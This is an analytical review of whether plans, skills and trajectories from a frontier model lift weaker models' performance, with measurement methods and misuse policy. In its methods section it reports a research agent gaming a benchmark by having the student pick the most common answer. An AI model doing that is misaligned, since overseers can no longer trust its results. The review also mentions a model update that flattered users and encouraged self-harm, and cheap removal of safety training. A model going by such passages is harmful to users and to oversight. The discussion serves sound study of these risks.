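# How much of a frontier model's ability passes to weaker models through its plans, skills and traces

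## The question and the models involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, and people can usually use it only through its developer's online service. But they can keep the plans, instructions, code and logs of finished work it produces for them, and give these to a weaker model that they can still use after their access to the frontier model ends. Researchers have measured how much of the stronger model's ability passes to the weaker one this way, mostly on harmless tasks such as programming, mathematics and web navigation. The answer matters for policy because developers sometimes release a powerful model to a few users first, or for a limited period, partly to limit its riskier uses.

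Suppose a programmer's subscription includes a frontier model for two weeks. She has the model inspect her company's accounting software, plan the most urgent repairs and write a general procedure for testing invoices. It also makes a few of the repairs while her computer logs every step. After two weeks, her subscription no longer includes the model. She downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, run privately and retrain, and gives it the plans, the procedure and the logs.

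The invented programmer's two weeks are based on a real offer. MacRumors reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and planned to include it in subscriptions until 22 June, after which subscribers would pay by use. A government order cut that period short, and a later promotion ran until 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. (The company has since made Fable models a standard part of its more expensive plans.) With a few days of included access left, the blogger henryaj urged readers in *Frantically using Fable* to have the model audit their code and write text plans for the ten most pressing improvements.

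Moving to an open model afterwards is also common practice. When Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions in open agent programs, Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide to keeping the agent and replacing its model. God of Prompt, a marketing newsletter, advised readers to have Fable write their standing project instructions "at a level Opus can follow but could never author" (Opus is Anthropic's next model down). The newsletter offers no evidence for this claim, which is the one that needs testing, because the frontier model has added nothing if the weaker model could have written equally good instructions itself.

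### What an agent is

A language model takes in text and returns text. It retains nothing between calls, so each prompt has to contain everything it needs. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. That program is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, attributes an agent's capability to the model, and its reliability and memory to the loop around the model.

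*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) is about robots, but the loop it describes also drives coding agents. On each turn, the scaffold gathers the context, which consists of standing instructions, the task and the results so far. The model reads this and returns an action, such as running the invoice tests. The scaffold executes the action, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. The task ends when the model returns text with no action.

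The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). Theta (θ) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sigma (Σ) stands for the scaffold, which the survey divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Another symbol, X, stands for the working state of the current job, such as intermediate plans and recent results, which the agent normally discards when the job ends.

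In these terms, the programmer loses the strong θ and substitutes a weaker one, but she can keep everything else. A plan for one repair goes into X. The invoice-testing procedure goes into Σ, where it is available for every later job. If she retrains the weaker model on her logs, she changes its θ.

A saved file helps only when the scaffold loads it into the model's context at the right moment. The context has limited room, and *Phronix* points out that the agent has to reconstruct from scratch whatever the scaffold leaves out. Even a folder of excellent procedures may help very little if the agent loads the wrong one.

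Usually a single model both plans and acts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of how the parts of a scaffold interfere with one another, treats planning as just an instruction to break a task into sub-goals. The two jobs can also be split between a planner, the model that writes the plan, and an executor, the model that carries it out.

### What separates a frontier model from an open-weight one

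Developers choose how much access to give people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the levels of access in a table. The most restricted models are those that only the company can use. Next come models that people can use through an application, models that other programs can use through an interface (an API), and models that customers can adapt through an API while the developer keeps the parameters private. If the developer publishes the parameters, also known as weights, the model is open-weight.

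In February 2026 the report put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight models on prominent benchmarks, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate of six months to a year. The gap varies a good deal. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. But Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a lead over the company's other models that grows with the length and complexity of the task. If the gap to open-weight models grows in the same way, plans and procedures should help most on long tasks because they break them into shorter ones, though this is a guess that experiments can test.

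The models differ more sharply in their safeguards than in their capability. A developer that hosts its model can train it to refuse certain requests and can also place checks outside it. Prompts to Fable 5 pass through classifiers, which sort requests by topic. The article *Behold Mythos!* reports that they flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). For some topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that these safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model, named Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

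Anyone running an open-weight model can leave off the checks that sit outside it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that enough further training can undo the safeguards inside any model, so developers can at most make removing them laborious. So far, removal has not taken much work. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a team that reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Safeguards on hosted models can be bypassed too, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably out of reach at present.

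That statement also shows how fast a developer can withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Ticong reported on 1 July that the White House had cleared both models after a cyber review (*White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026).

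A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it has released the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it published the weights, and people were soon downloading the model more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, every existing copy would still run. Hosting sites can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual misuse according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, a determined person needs only one copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but it cannot make people install it.

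The weaker model in the programmer's story could also be a cheaper hosted one, as it is for many users. The developer of a hosted model can monitor it or switch it off, so misuse is easier to limit than with open weights.

### What the user can carry away

The folder can hold several kinds of material, which differ in how many tasks they serve and whether the user needs to go back to the frontier model.

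| What the user keeps | What it is | Tasks it serves | Further contact with the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Ordered steps for one job | One | None to carry it out; some if a step fails and the weaker model cannot revise the plan |
| Decomposition | One job cut into smaller jobs that a model can do separately | One | None, provided the weaker model can do each part and join the results |
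| Skill or scaffold | A reusable written procedure, sometimes with code, or the program that runs the agent | Many of one type | None until the tools or the work change |
| Trajectory | The full record of a model's steps on a job, with its actions and what came back | One as a record; many as an example or as training material | None to reuse it; more access to collect more |
| Model trained on trajectories | The weaker model with altered parameters | Many, possibly including new types | None |

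Skills are easy to move between models because they are mostly plain text. OpenAI describes its own as reusable, versioned instructions that follow an open standard, so a skill written by one company's model can be used outside that company's products. On his blog, the investor Tunguz describes an arrangement in which a frontier model writes and refines the skill files and a small open-weight model carries them out on a local machine. He calls this skill distillation. The name is a little misleading, because the files give the small model better instructions without changing the model itself.

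With training, by contrast, the user collects trajectories, adjusts the weaker model's parameters until its outputs resemble them, and can then delete the trajectories. A user who trains an open-weight model on her own hardware owns a model that no one can recall, whereas a variant trained through a developer's interface stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can remove it.

A trajectory is also not quite the same as a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes as it works out an answer. A user can log an agent's actions and their results without seeing the reasoning behind them.

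The table omits repeated consultation, in which the weaker model does most of the work and asks the stronger one questions along the way, because this requires continued access to the stronger model. When access ends, the user keeps only the answers already given.

### Information, method and ability

Say an accounting program overcharges some customers by a cent. A frontier model finds that the tax routine rounds each line of the invoice before adding them up, and it writes a plan to move the rounding to the end. A weaker model that follows the plan will fix the fault, and so would a junior employee who had never thought about rounding, because the plan contains the answer. This is transferred information, and it has no further use once the fault is fixed.

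The plan could instead explain how to find the fault by recomputing one faulty invoice by hand, comparing the figures after every step, and stopping at the first difference. This transferred method also works for other faults in other invoices, but it leaves more to the weaker model, which has to do the recomputing, notice the discrepancy and work out a repair. *Phronix* similarly argues that skills carry judgment, are only as good as their author's knowledge, and leave the execution to the model that uses them.

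If ability had transferred, the weaker model would succeed at new tasks that it would have failed before. One test is whether it can find the cause of a fault in a payroll program that the frontier model never saw, when nothing in the folder describes that fault.

People confuse these because all of them raise the score on the original invoice fault, and only testing on a new task distinguishes them. The type of file doesn't show which one was passed on either. A skill may contain a finished script that solves the test problem, so that it passes on information even though it is presented as method. A model trained on trajectories may have memorised solutions. So when an experiment reports how much of the gap between the weak and the strong model the help closed, it matters a great deal whether the test tasks resembled those the frontier model had already worked through.

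Whether a skill gives a weaker model more "ability" is arguable. The model's parameters θ stay the same, but the agent, which combines θ with the skill files Σ, may handle jobs it could not handle before. The agent is the relevant thing to measure for someone worried about what a user can get done, because the user keeps both the files and the model.

### Why this matters for misuse

A developer's controls all act on its service. Toh and Jain list what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They point out that publishing the weights gives up all these controls over every downloaded copy. A developer is equally unable to control a text file on a user's disk. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers still had the plans and skills they had saved since the launch.

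A saved procedure is less worrying than a set of weights because it does nothing until a model capable enough to follow it reads it. The frontier model's safeguards were also running when the user asked for the procedure, so a request that the developer blocked left nothing to save. Material that passed every check because it was legitimate is a harder problem. A good general procedure for finding faults in software helps people attack programs as well as repair them, and an attacker can give it to an unmonitored open-weight model that someone has trained not to refuse.

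How much a developer achieves by cutting off a user depends on whether the user has already extracted information, methods or ability from the frontier model. Information answers only the questions the user thought to ask, and the developer had a chance to screen each one. Methods help with more tasks, but only those the open-weight model can carry out. Ability would be the serious problem for a policy of limited access, because two weeks of use would give the user lasting help with tasks the developer never had a chance to screen. Anthropic's classifiers flag distillation alongside cybersecurity and biology, so the company evidently does not consider that case far-fetched.

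## How the transfer is measured

The help a weaker model gets from a stronger one is easiest to judge as a share of the gap between them. Researchers score the weaker model alone, the weaker model with help and the stronger model alone on the same tasks, and then calculate:

gap recovered = (weak with help − weak alone) / (strong alone − weak alone)

Suppose the programmer's open-weight model can repair 30% of the faults in a test set and the frontier model can repair 80%. With the frontier model's plans, the open-weight model repairs 55%. It has gained 25 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the gap recovered is 0.5, or 50%.

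A value of 0 means the help made no difference, 1 means the weaker model caught up with the stronger one, and a negative value means the help made the weaker model worse. For example, *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) gave plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that drafts its whole answer at once and then refines it. On small Sudoku puzzles, the plans cut its score from 11.6% to as low as 5.7%. According to St Sauver, this happened because a short plan in words cannot keep track of a grid and takes up room the solution needs.

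A value above 1 means that the weaker model, with help, outperforms the stronger one. Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sometimes saw this in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, where models wrote programs for graphics chips. DeepSeek-V3.2 with plans from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 sometimes succeeded more often than R1 did. They think the weaker model followed the plans cautiously, while R1 took risks to make its code faster. The stronger model's score is therefore not an upper limit. Reusable skills can also raise a weaker model's score above that of the model that wrote them.

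The gap recovered becomes erratic when the two models have similar scores. If they score 78% and 80% on 100 tasks, a single lucky success changes it by 50 percentage points, so it should be reported with the raw scores.

### Where the measure comes from

The formula comes from research on transfer in the opposite direction, from weaker models to stronger ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect teaching. The "performance gap recovered" is the share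 of the gap between the small model's score and this copy's score that the larger model closed when trained on the small model's labels.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong student when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when the two models were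 close in size. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

Later work found the same unevenness. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B as the student and a half-billion-parameter model as the supervisor. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left a gap to recover, but by very different amounts, and most attempts to improve the method brought no consistent gain. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers recovered 23% of the gap on chat tasks in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then raised this to 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% in mathematics but only 47% in coding, and their second-best made coding worse. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the best method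 on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models. Each figure for gap recovered comes from one pair of models, one method and one kind of task, so applying it to others is risky.

One of those agents also found a way to score well without using the teacher. It found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it instructed the student to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry, but the same thing can happen by accident in any experiment that credits the teacher with all of the student's gains.

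A value of 1 means something different in these experiments, although the formula looks the same. Here the student is the stronger model, and a value of 1 means it matches its own best performance, so the labels only have to bring out what it learned in its original training. When a frontier model writes plans for a weaker one, a value of 1 means the weaker model matches another model's performance, and it may lack the abilities to do that. OpenAI's 80% therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a frontier model's ability passes through a plan.

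The importance of the learner does carry over. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment at 154 stages of one open model's original training and 317 stages of another's. The larger model could not outdo its small supervisor at the earliest stages, began to do so only after more training, and eventually levelled off. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theory consistent with this, in which weak labels draw out a feature that the strong model already has.

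Plans have a similar limit, because the executor still has to carry them out. St Sauver classified LLaDA's errors on 169 school maths problems that it still got wrong with Sonnet's plans. In 59% of them, the plan was right but LLaDA made an arithmetic mistake.

### The stronger planner and the habit of planning

The 50% in the programmer's example overstates the frontier model's contribution, because writing any plan before starting can help. A sound test therefore includes a self-plan control, in which the weaker model writes its own plan and then follows it. Suppose her model repairs 35% of the faults this way. Planning alone then accounts for 5 of the 25 points, and the frontier model's better plan accounts for the other 20, which is 40% of the gap. Only those 20 points count as uplift, the extra performance she could not have had without the frontier model.

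How much this control matters varies between models, so each study has to measure the self-plan score for itself. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) found that a coding model's own plans gave it more than a third of the gain it got from a frontier model's plans. But LLaDA scored 74.9% on school maths with its own plans and 75.6% with none, a difference well within chance.

The score with no plan is still necessary, because a model's own plans can lower its performance. Chong and colleagues found that models wrote worse code when they planned without feedback from testing tools. If the programmer's model repaired 30% of the faults with no plan, 25% with its own plans and 55% with the frontier model's plans, comparing only the last two scores would show a gain of 30 points, although the gain over working without a plan is only 25.

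Calculating how much of the gap between two models a plan closes requires the stronger model's own score. Sonnet's plans raised LLaDA's score on school maths by 11.6 points, from 75.6% to 87.2%, but St Sauver's comparison of planners gives no score for Sonnet solving the problems itself. The plans closed about half the gap if Sonnet would have scored 99%, and about four fifths if it would have scored 90%.

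Some of a plan's effect may have nothing to do with its meaning. St Sauver also tried random text as filler, which raised LLaDA's maths score by 2.6 points. The real plan's words in scrambled order raised it by 4.4 points, compared with 11.3 for the intact plan in the same run. Plans with a plausible but wrong approach lowered the score by 16.3 points, so the model was following what it read. Chong and colleagues used a similar control, a fixed, empty template as long as a real plan, and found that it mainly hurt the weaker models.

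### Equal budgets

Help usually involves extra work, such as a planner reading a whole program before the executor starts, and that work might improve the result whichever model does it. In *DCAS*, the planner had up to 500 turns on top of the executor's 100. The self-plan condition, in which the executor writes its own plan, had the same allowance, so comparing frontier plans with self-plans is fairer than comparing them with no plan.

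Studies of agent teams show that comparisons with unequal budgets can mislead. Teams tend to use more tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, than a single agent does. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same number of tokens for reasoning, on questions that require several linked facts, and the single agents matched or beat the teams. Which side wins can also depend on the size of the budget. *PACE* (2026) breaks down one such comparison, by Tran and Kiela, and finds that a team of debating agents led by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, which was too few for either side to finish reasoning. The team trailed by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points at 1,000 tokens and above.

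Splitting the work between a planner and an executor also seems to add little in itself. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) compares a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent that makes the same total number of model calls. The team improved by 11.2 points and the single agent by 9.7, a difference within noise. Even with two to three times the compute, the team only tied with the single agent.

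A fair comparison for the programmer gives her weaker model as many tokens for its own planning as the frontier model used, and the same budget for repairs afterwards. A much larger budget is also worth trying, since someone who runs a model on her own hardware can leave it running. When St Sauver doubled LLaDA's refinement steps without giving it a plan, its score on school maths rose by 3.7 points, about a third of what Sonnet's plans added.

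### Leaked answers

A planner often has to solve a task to plan it. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour et al., 2026) describes a planning system that works out a solution and then extracts the steps from it, leaving out the details. If a detail such as the final answer stays in the plan, the executor can copy it, and the experiment then measures copying.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies how partial solutions help models, takes steps to keep those solutions from revealing the answer. A second model rewrites a frontier model's correct solutions so that they stop before the final step, and a program then searches each rewritten solution for the answer. Most matches were harmless, for instance because the same number appeared in the question. Only four solutions on one benchmark and two on the other gave the answer away.

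St Sauver kept the plans that leaked the answer and measured their effect. In 212 of the 1,319 school maths problems, Sonnet's plan contained the correct number when the question did not. LLaDA solved 88.7% of these and 80.1% of the problems whose plans did not contain the answer. St Sauver concludes that leaks explain at most 12% of the gain. That seems about right for literal answers, but a search for the answer would miss a plan that gives every step except the last, which leaves the executor very little to do.

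### What an average hides

Even a test with all these controls can give a misleading average. A developer that limits access to a model has less reason to worry about tasks that open-weight models already complete sometimes than about tasks they never complete. Suppose the programmer's test set contains equal numbers of each. The figures here are invented, and the totals are the same as before.

| Faults | Weak alone | Weak with frontier plans | Strong alone | Gap recovered |
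|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the weak model sometimes repairs | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those it never repairs | 0% | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| All | 30% | 55% | 80% | 50% |

Here the plans mostly made the model reliable at tasks it could already do. The model could also have reached 55% by staying at 60% on the first group and rising from 0% to 50% on the second. The overall gap recovered would still be 50%, but the developer would have far more to worry about because the plans would have enabled the model to do tasks it couldn't do before.

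Averages also hide the damage that plans do. St Sauver tested LLaDA on 256 puzzles in which it had to combine three numbers to reach a target. It solved about 49 alone and about 80 with Sonnet's plans. Those 80 included only 22 of the original 49, so the net gain of about 31 puzzles consists of about 58 new successes minus about 27 puzzles that LLaDA had solved without a plan.

Establishing that a model never solves a task takes many attempts. A model that succeeds one time in five will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time. An experimenter who stopped there and then gave the model a plan could credit the plan with a success that was only luck. The chance that the same model fails twenty attempts in a row is about 1%.

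### Testing after access has ended

In most of these experiments, the weaker model gets a new plan for every test task, but the programmer stops getting them after two weeks. To measure what she retains, experimenters would have to remove the frontier model and then set tasks it had never worked on.

Experimenters could give one group of users the frontier model for a fixed period to work on a first set of tasks, and let them keep everything it produces. A second group would have the same amount of time and tokens but only the weaker model, and would build up its own plans, skills and logs. The experimenters would then end the first group's access to the frontier model and give everyone a second set of tasks, with the same weaker model and the same budget. The difference between the groups' scores is the lasting uplift. If the frontier model also attempts the second set alone, they can calculate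 the gap recovered, using the second group's score in place of "weak alone".

The tasks have to be new, because on repeated tasks a folder of finished answers would work as well as a folder of good methods. They also have to stay secret until access ends, or the first group will spend its last days collecting plans for them. Some should be similar to the earlier work, such as other invoice faults, and some should be less similar, such as the payroll fault that nothing in the programmer's folder describes.

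A user who has one goal and knows it in advance needs only one good plan, so a different test would suit them. In that test, the experimenters should announce the task at the start and end access to the frontier model before it can finish the task.

None of the experiments above follows the full withdrawal design, though someone may have run it elsewhere. Thangarajah and colleagues come closest, in another part of their work. They trained a coding model on 576 successful trajectories from GLM-4.7, a stronger open-weight model. With no outside planner, the trained model solved more software issues from outside the training set than it had before. But they did not train a comparison model on its own successful trajectories, so some of the gain may come from practice with the tools and the format, which doesn't require a stronger model.

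## Plans written once and carried out by a weaker model

The simplest thing the programmer can keep is a plan for one job. Suppose that on the last day of her subscription, the frontier model writes a six-step plan for fixing the rounding bug in the invoices, listing the files to change and the tests to run.

The next morning, her open-weight model gets the original request and the six steps. It opens the first file, makes the change, runs a test and moves on. At step four, it finds that a refund routine also uses the rounding code. The frontier model missed this, so the plan doesn't cover refunds, and the weaker model has to decide whether to change that routine too. The plan's value depends on how often such gaps occur and how well the weaker model handles them.

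### One executor with plans from different models

Thangarajah and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the programmer's situation. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub software issues with tests for checking each repair. The executor was always Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight coding model, with one attempt at each issue. It ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, which normally works only with Anthropic's models. The researchers' own software, DCAS, redirected the scaffold's calls to Qwen.

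In the no-plan condition, the executor received only the issue description. In the self-plan condition, it first wrote a repair plan of at most eight steps without changing any code. In the external-plan condition, another model wrote the plan. Each Claude planner ran in two versions. In one, the named model handled every call during planning. In the other, Claude Code kept its default settings, which may pass easy jobs such as fetching files to a smaller model.

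| Author of the plan | Issues solved | Share of 500 | Gain over no plan | Gain over self-plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 214 | 42.8% | – | – |
| The executor itself | 241 | 48.2% | 5.4 points | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (open-weight) | 246 | 49.2% | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, every call | 271 | 54.2% | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, default settings | 280 | 56.0% | 13.2 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, either version | 289 | 57.8% | 15.0 | 9.6 |

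The executor made 48 more repairs with Sonnet's plans than with its own, a substantial gain from eight-step plans. Using a larger planner was not enough to produce this gain. Qwen3-Coder-480B has sixteen times as many parameters as the executor, but its plans added only five repairs, which could easily be chance.

Thangarajah and colleagues do not report Sonnet's own score in this scaffold, so any estimate of how much of the gap its plans closed is rough. They mention that a strong frontier model solves more than 74% of these issues in a much simpler scaffold. If Sonnet would have solved 74% here, its plans closed 37% of the gap that remained after self-planning, or 30% if it would have solved 80%. So about two thirds of the frontier model's advantage probably did not pass through the plan, even though the planner could explore the code and tell the executor where the fault was.

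The frontier models' plans were tested only in Claude Code, and they might also add less in other scaffolds. With its own plans, the executor scored 5.4 points higher in Claude Code, but only 1.4 points higher in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent, two open-source alternatives.

### Why Sonnet's plans beat those of Opus

Opus 4.5's plans led to fewer repairs than Sonnet 4.5's, even though Opus is the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest two reasons but test neither. The first is that Opus may write plans that assume reasoning the small executor can't do. For the invoice fault, "make rounding consistent across all order types" would be enough for an expert, but a beginner would need to know which line to delete and where to put the new one. Sonnet's plans may include more of this detail. The second is that Sonnet's way of writing may suit the scaffold better, because people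 mostly run Claude Code with models of Sonnet's class.

Sonnet's lead may also be luck. It is 18 issues over one Opus run and 9 over the other, and the two Opus runs differ by 9. With 500 issues and a single attempt at each, a score near 57% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, or 11 issues. Repeated runs would show whether the lead is real. If it is, researchers could give both models' plans to a series of stronger executors. If Opus's plans assume too much, its disadvantage should shrink as the executors get stronger.

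### Whether the planner or the executor matters more

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *PEAR* that a weak planner hurts results more than a weak executor does. Their 84 tasks are office errands such as changing a rent payment, booking a hotel or adding a lunch to a calendar. The planner divides the request into small jobs, and the executor does each one by calling software tools. Unlike the frontier model in the programmer's story, the planner sees the results and can replan, so a plan written once would probably score lower.

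The study includes enough pairings of planner and executor to calculate the gap recovered. Runs in which the weaker model both writes and carries out the plan serve as the self-plan control.

| Planner and executor | Weaker model in both roles | Stronger planner, weaker executor | Stronger model in both roles | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for GPT-5-nano | 57.7% | 72.3% | 68.1% | 141% |
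| GPT-5-mini for GPT-5-nano | 57.7% | 71.8% | 70.2% | 113% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro for Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% | 48.6% | 64.2% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 64.4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 77.4% | 79.3% | 84.9% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for DeepSeek-V3 | 76.2% | 75.0% | 79.0% | −42% |

The DeepSeek figure means little because the two models are less than three points apart. GPT-5-nano plans poorly but can evidently make the tool calls for these errands as well as GPT-5 can, so a better planner closes the whole gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash has trouble with both planning and the tool calls, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro's planning closes only about half of the gap.

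The Gemini scores also show that improving both roles helps much more than the separate gains would suggest. With 2.0 Flash as both planner and executor, the system completed 29.6% of the tasks. Using 2.5 Flash as the planner added 11 points and using it as the executor added 4, but using it for both added 35. Dong and colleagues are right that the planner matters more when only one of the two improves, but the executor still matters a great deal when the plan is good. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, replacing 2.0 Flash with 2.5 Flash as the executor raised the score by another 20 points.

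The same study bears on the puzzle about Sonnet and Opus. Opus 4.1's plans did about as well as Sonnet 4's when the older Sonnet 3.7 carried them out (80.0% against 79.3%), but worse when Sonnet 4 did (80.6% against 84.9%). If Opus's plans assumed too much, the gap should have been larger with Sonnet 3.7, the weaker executor. The 84.9% came from Sonnet 4 following its own plans, so a model may work best with plans in its own style. The study also used older models and easier tasks.

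Chong and colleagues looked for such an effect of style in programs for graphics chips. They gave plans from two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, to two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B. To keep the comparison fair, they started every pair of planner and executor from the same unfinished programs, saved from a different model's run. Each planner received reports from a debugger, a code analyser and a tool that measures speed. The executor then had five tries at rewriting the program so that it ran correctly, or correctly and faster than a reference version.

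The stronger models' plans consistently beat the weaker models' own. The gain was larger within a family, so DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with DeepSeek's plans and Qwen3-Coder with Qwen's. Chong and colleagues suggest that models with similar training data interpret each other's plans more easily. The evidence for this is weak because it covers only two families and two weak models, and other results count against it. In the SWE-bench experiment, where Qwen3-Coder-30B is also the executor, it gained one point from the plans of a larger model in its family and almost ten from Sonnet's. In *PEAR*, V3 gained nothing from R1, which belongs to the same family. Sharing a family may help a weaker model use a good plan, but it doesn't seem to make up for the lack of one.

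Another of their controls matters more for a user who saves plans to use later. The researchers shuffled the tool reports so that the planner worked from measurements of a different program, and success fell for all four models. A plan based on wrong facts is harmful, and the facts in a saved plan gradually become wrong as the program changes.

A stronger planner seems to help when the executor can do the individual steps but would have chosen the wrong ones, which would explain most of these results. GPT-5-nano booking hotels fits this description almost perfectly, but Qwen3-Coder repairing software fits only partly, because the executor still has to write correct code at each step. This would also explain why a slightly stronger planner often adds nothing, since the weaker model would have chosen much the same steps.

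The experiments also differ in how long a plan has to last. The planners in *PEAR* could revise their plans after each round of results, and those of Chong and colleagues wrote a new plan for every version of the program. On SWE-bench, one plan had to last for up to 100 turns. Only the SWE-bench plan resembles one that someone keeps after losing access to the stronger model, so a third of the gap is a better guess for the programmer than the 141% reached by the best pair in *PEAR*.

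### The form of the plan

All these plans were written as ordinary instructions, but a planner can also write a checklist or something close to a computer program. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of plan on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites. The planner saw the goal and one screenshot of the starting page, wrote its plan and took no further part. The executor then had up to 30 actions.

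For a task such as ordering a mouth guard, a sequential plan would be to search for the product, compare the results, choose one and pay. A checklist gives the conditions that must hold at the end, such as the right product in the basket and a complete address, and leaves their order to the executor. Pseudocode sets out the task like a simple program, with loops and branches, so it can include what to do if the first search finds nothing. A narrative describes the same steps in a paragraph.

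To find hard tasks, the researchers had five models attempt each of 381 tasks five times without a separate planner, and kept the 158 that nobody solved. They then tested GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all nine combinations of planner and executor. The table gives the share of hard tasks that each executor solved at least once in five runs, averaged over the three planners.

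| Executor | Steps | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.6% | 6.1% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 8.7% |

No form of plan is best for every model. Qwen did better with checklists, whichever model wrote them. GPT-4.1-mini solved about as many tasks with steps as with narratives, but it was more reliable with narratives. It repeated a success in 75% of runs when following its own narratives, compared with 42% when following its own steps. Such differences are small in absolute terms, since one percentage point here is fewer than two tasks. A user who knows which weaker model will carry out the plan could ask the frontier model to write it in two forms and try both.

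Agents with plans solved 45 of the 158 tasks that agents without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts. Zambrano and colleagues give planning too much credit by attributing all 45 successes to it. The agents with plans had almost 200 attempts at each task across all the combinations, and more attempts without a plan would also have solved some of the tasks, because the number of unsolved tasks was still falling as runs were added, from 188 after one run per model to 158 after five.

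In this study the executor made more difference than the planner, the reverse of what *PEAR* found. Averaged over everything else, the share of solved tasks ranged from 4.5% to 7.9% depending on the executor, but only from 5.5% to 6.5% depending on the planner. This is probably because the planners saw only one screenshot, which couldn't tell them what was on later pages, so the better planners had little chance to do better. The frontier planners on SWE-bench, by contrast, could read the whole program first. A plan can pass on only what the planner has found out, so before her access ends, the programmer should let the frontier model look through as much of the accounting software as possible.

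Too much detail in a plan can also do harm. On 14 easy tasks that every model could already do, executors sometimes failed because the plan gave the exact words of a button or heading and the page used different ones. A general description would have let them find the right element.

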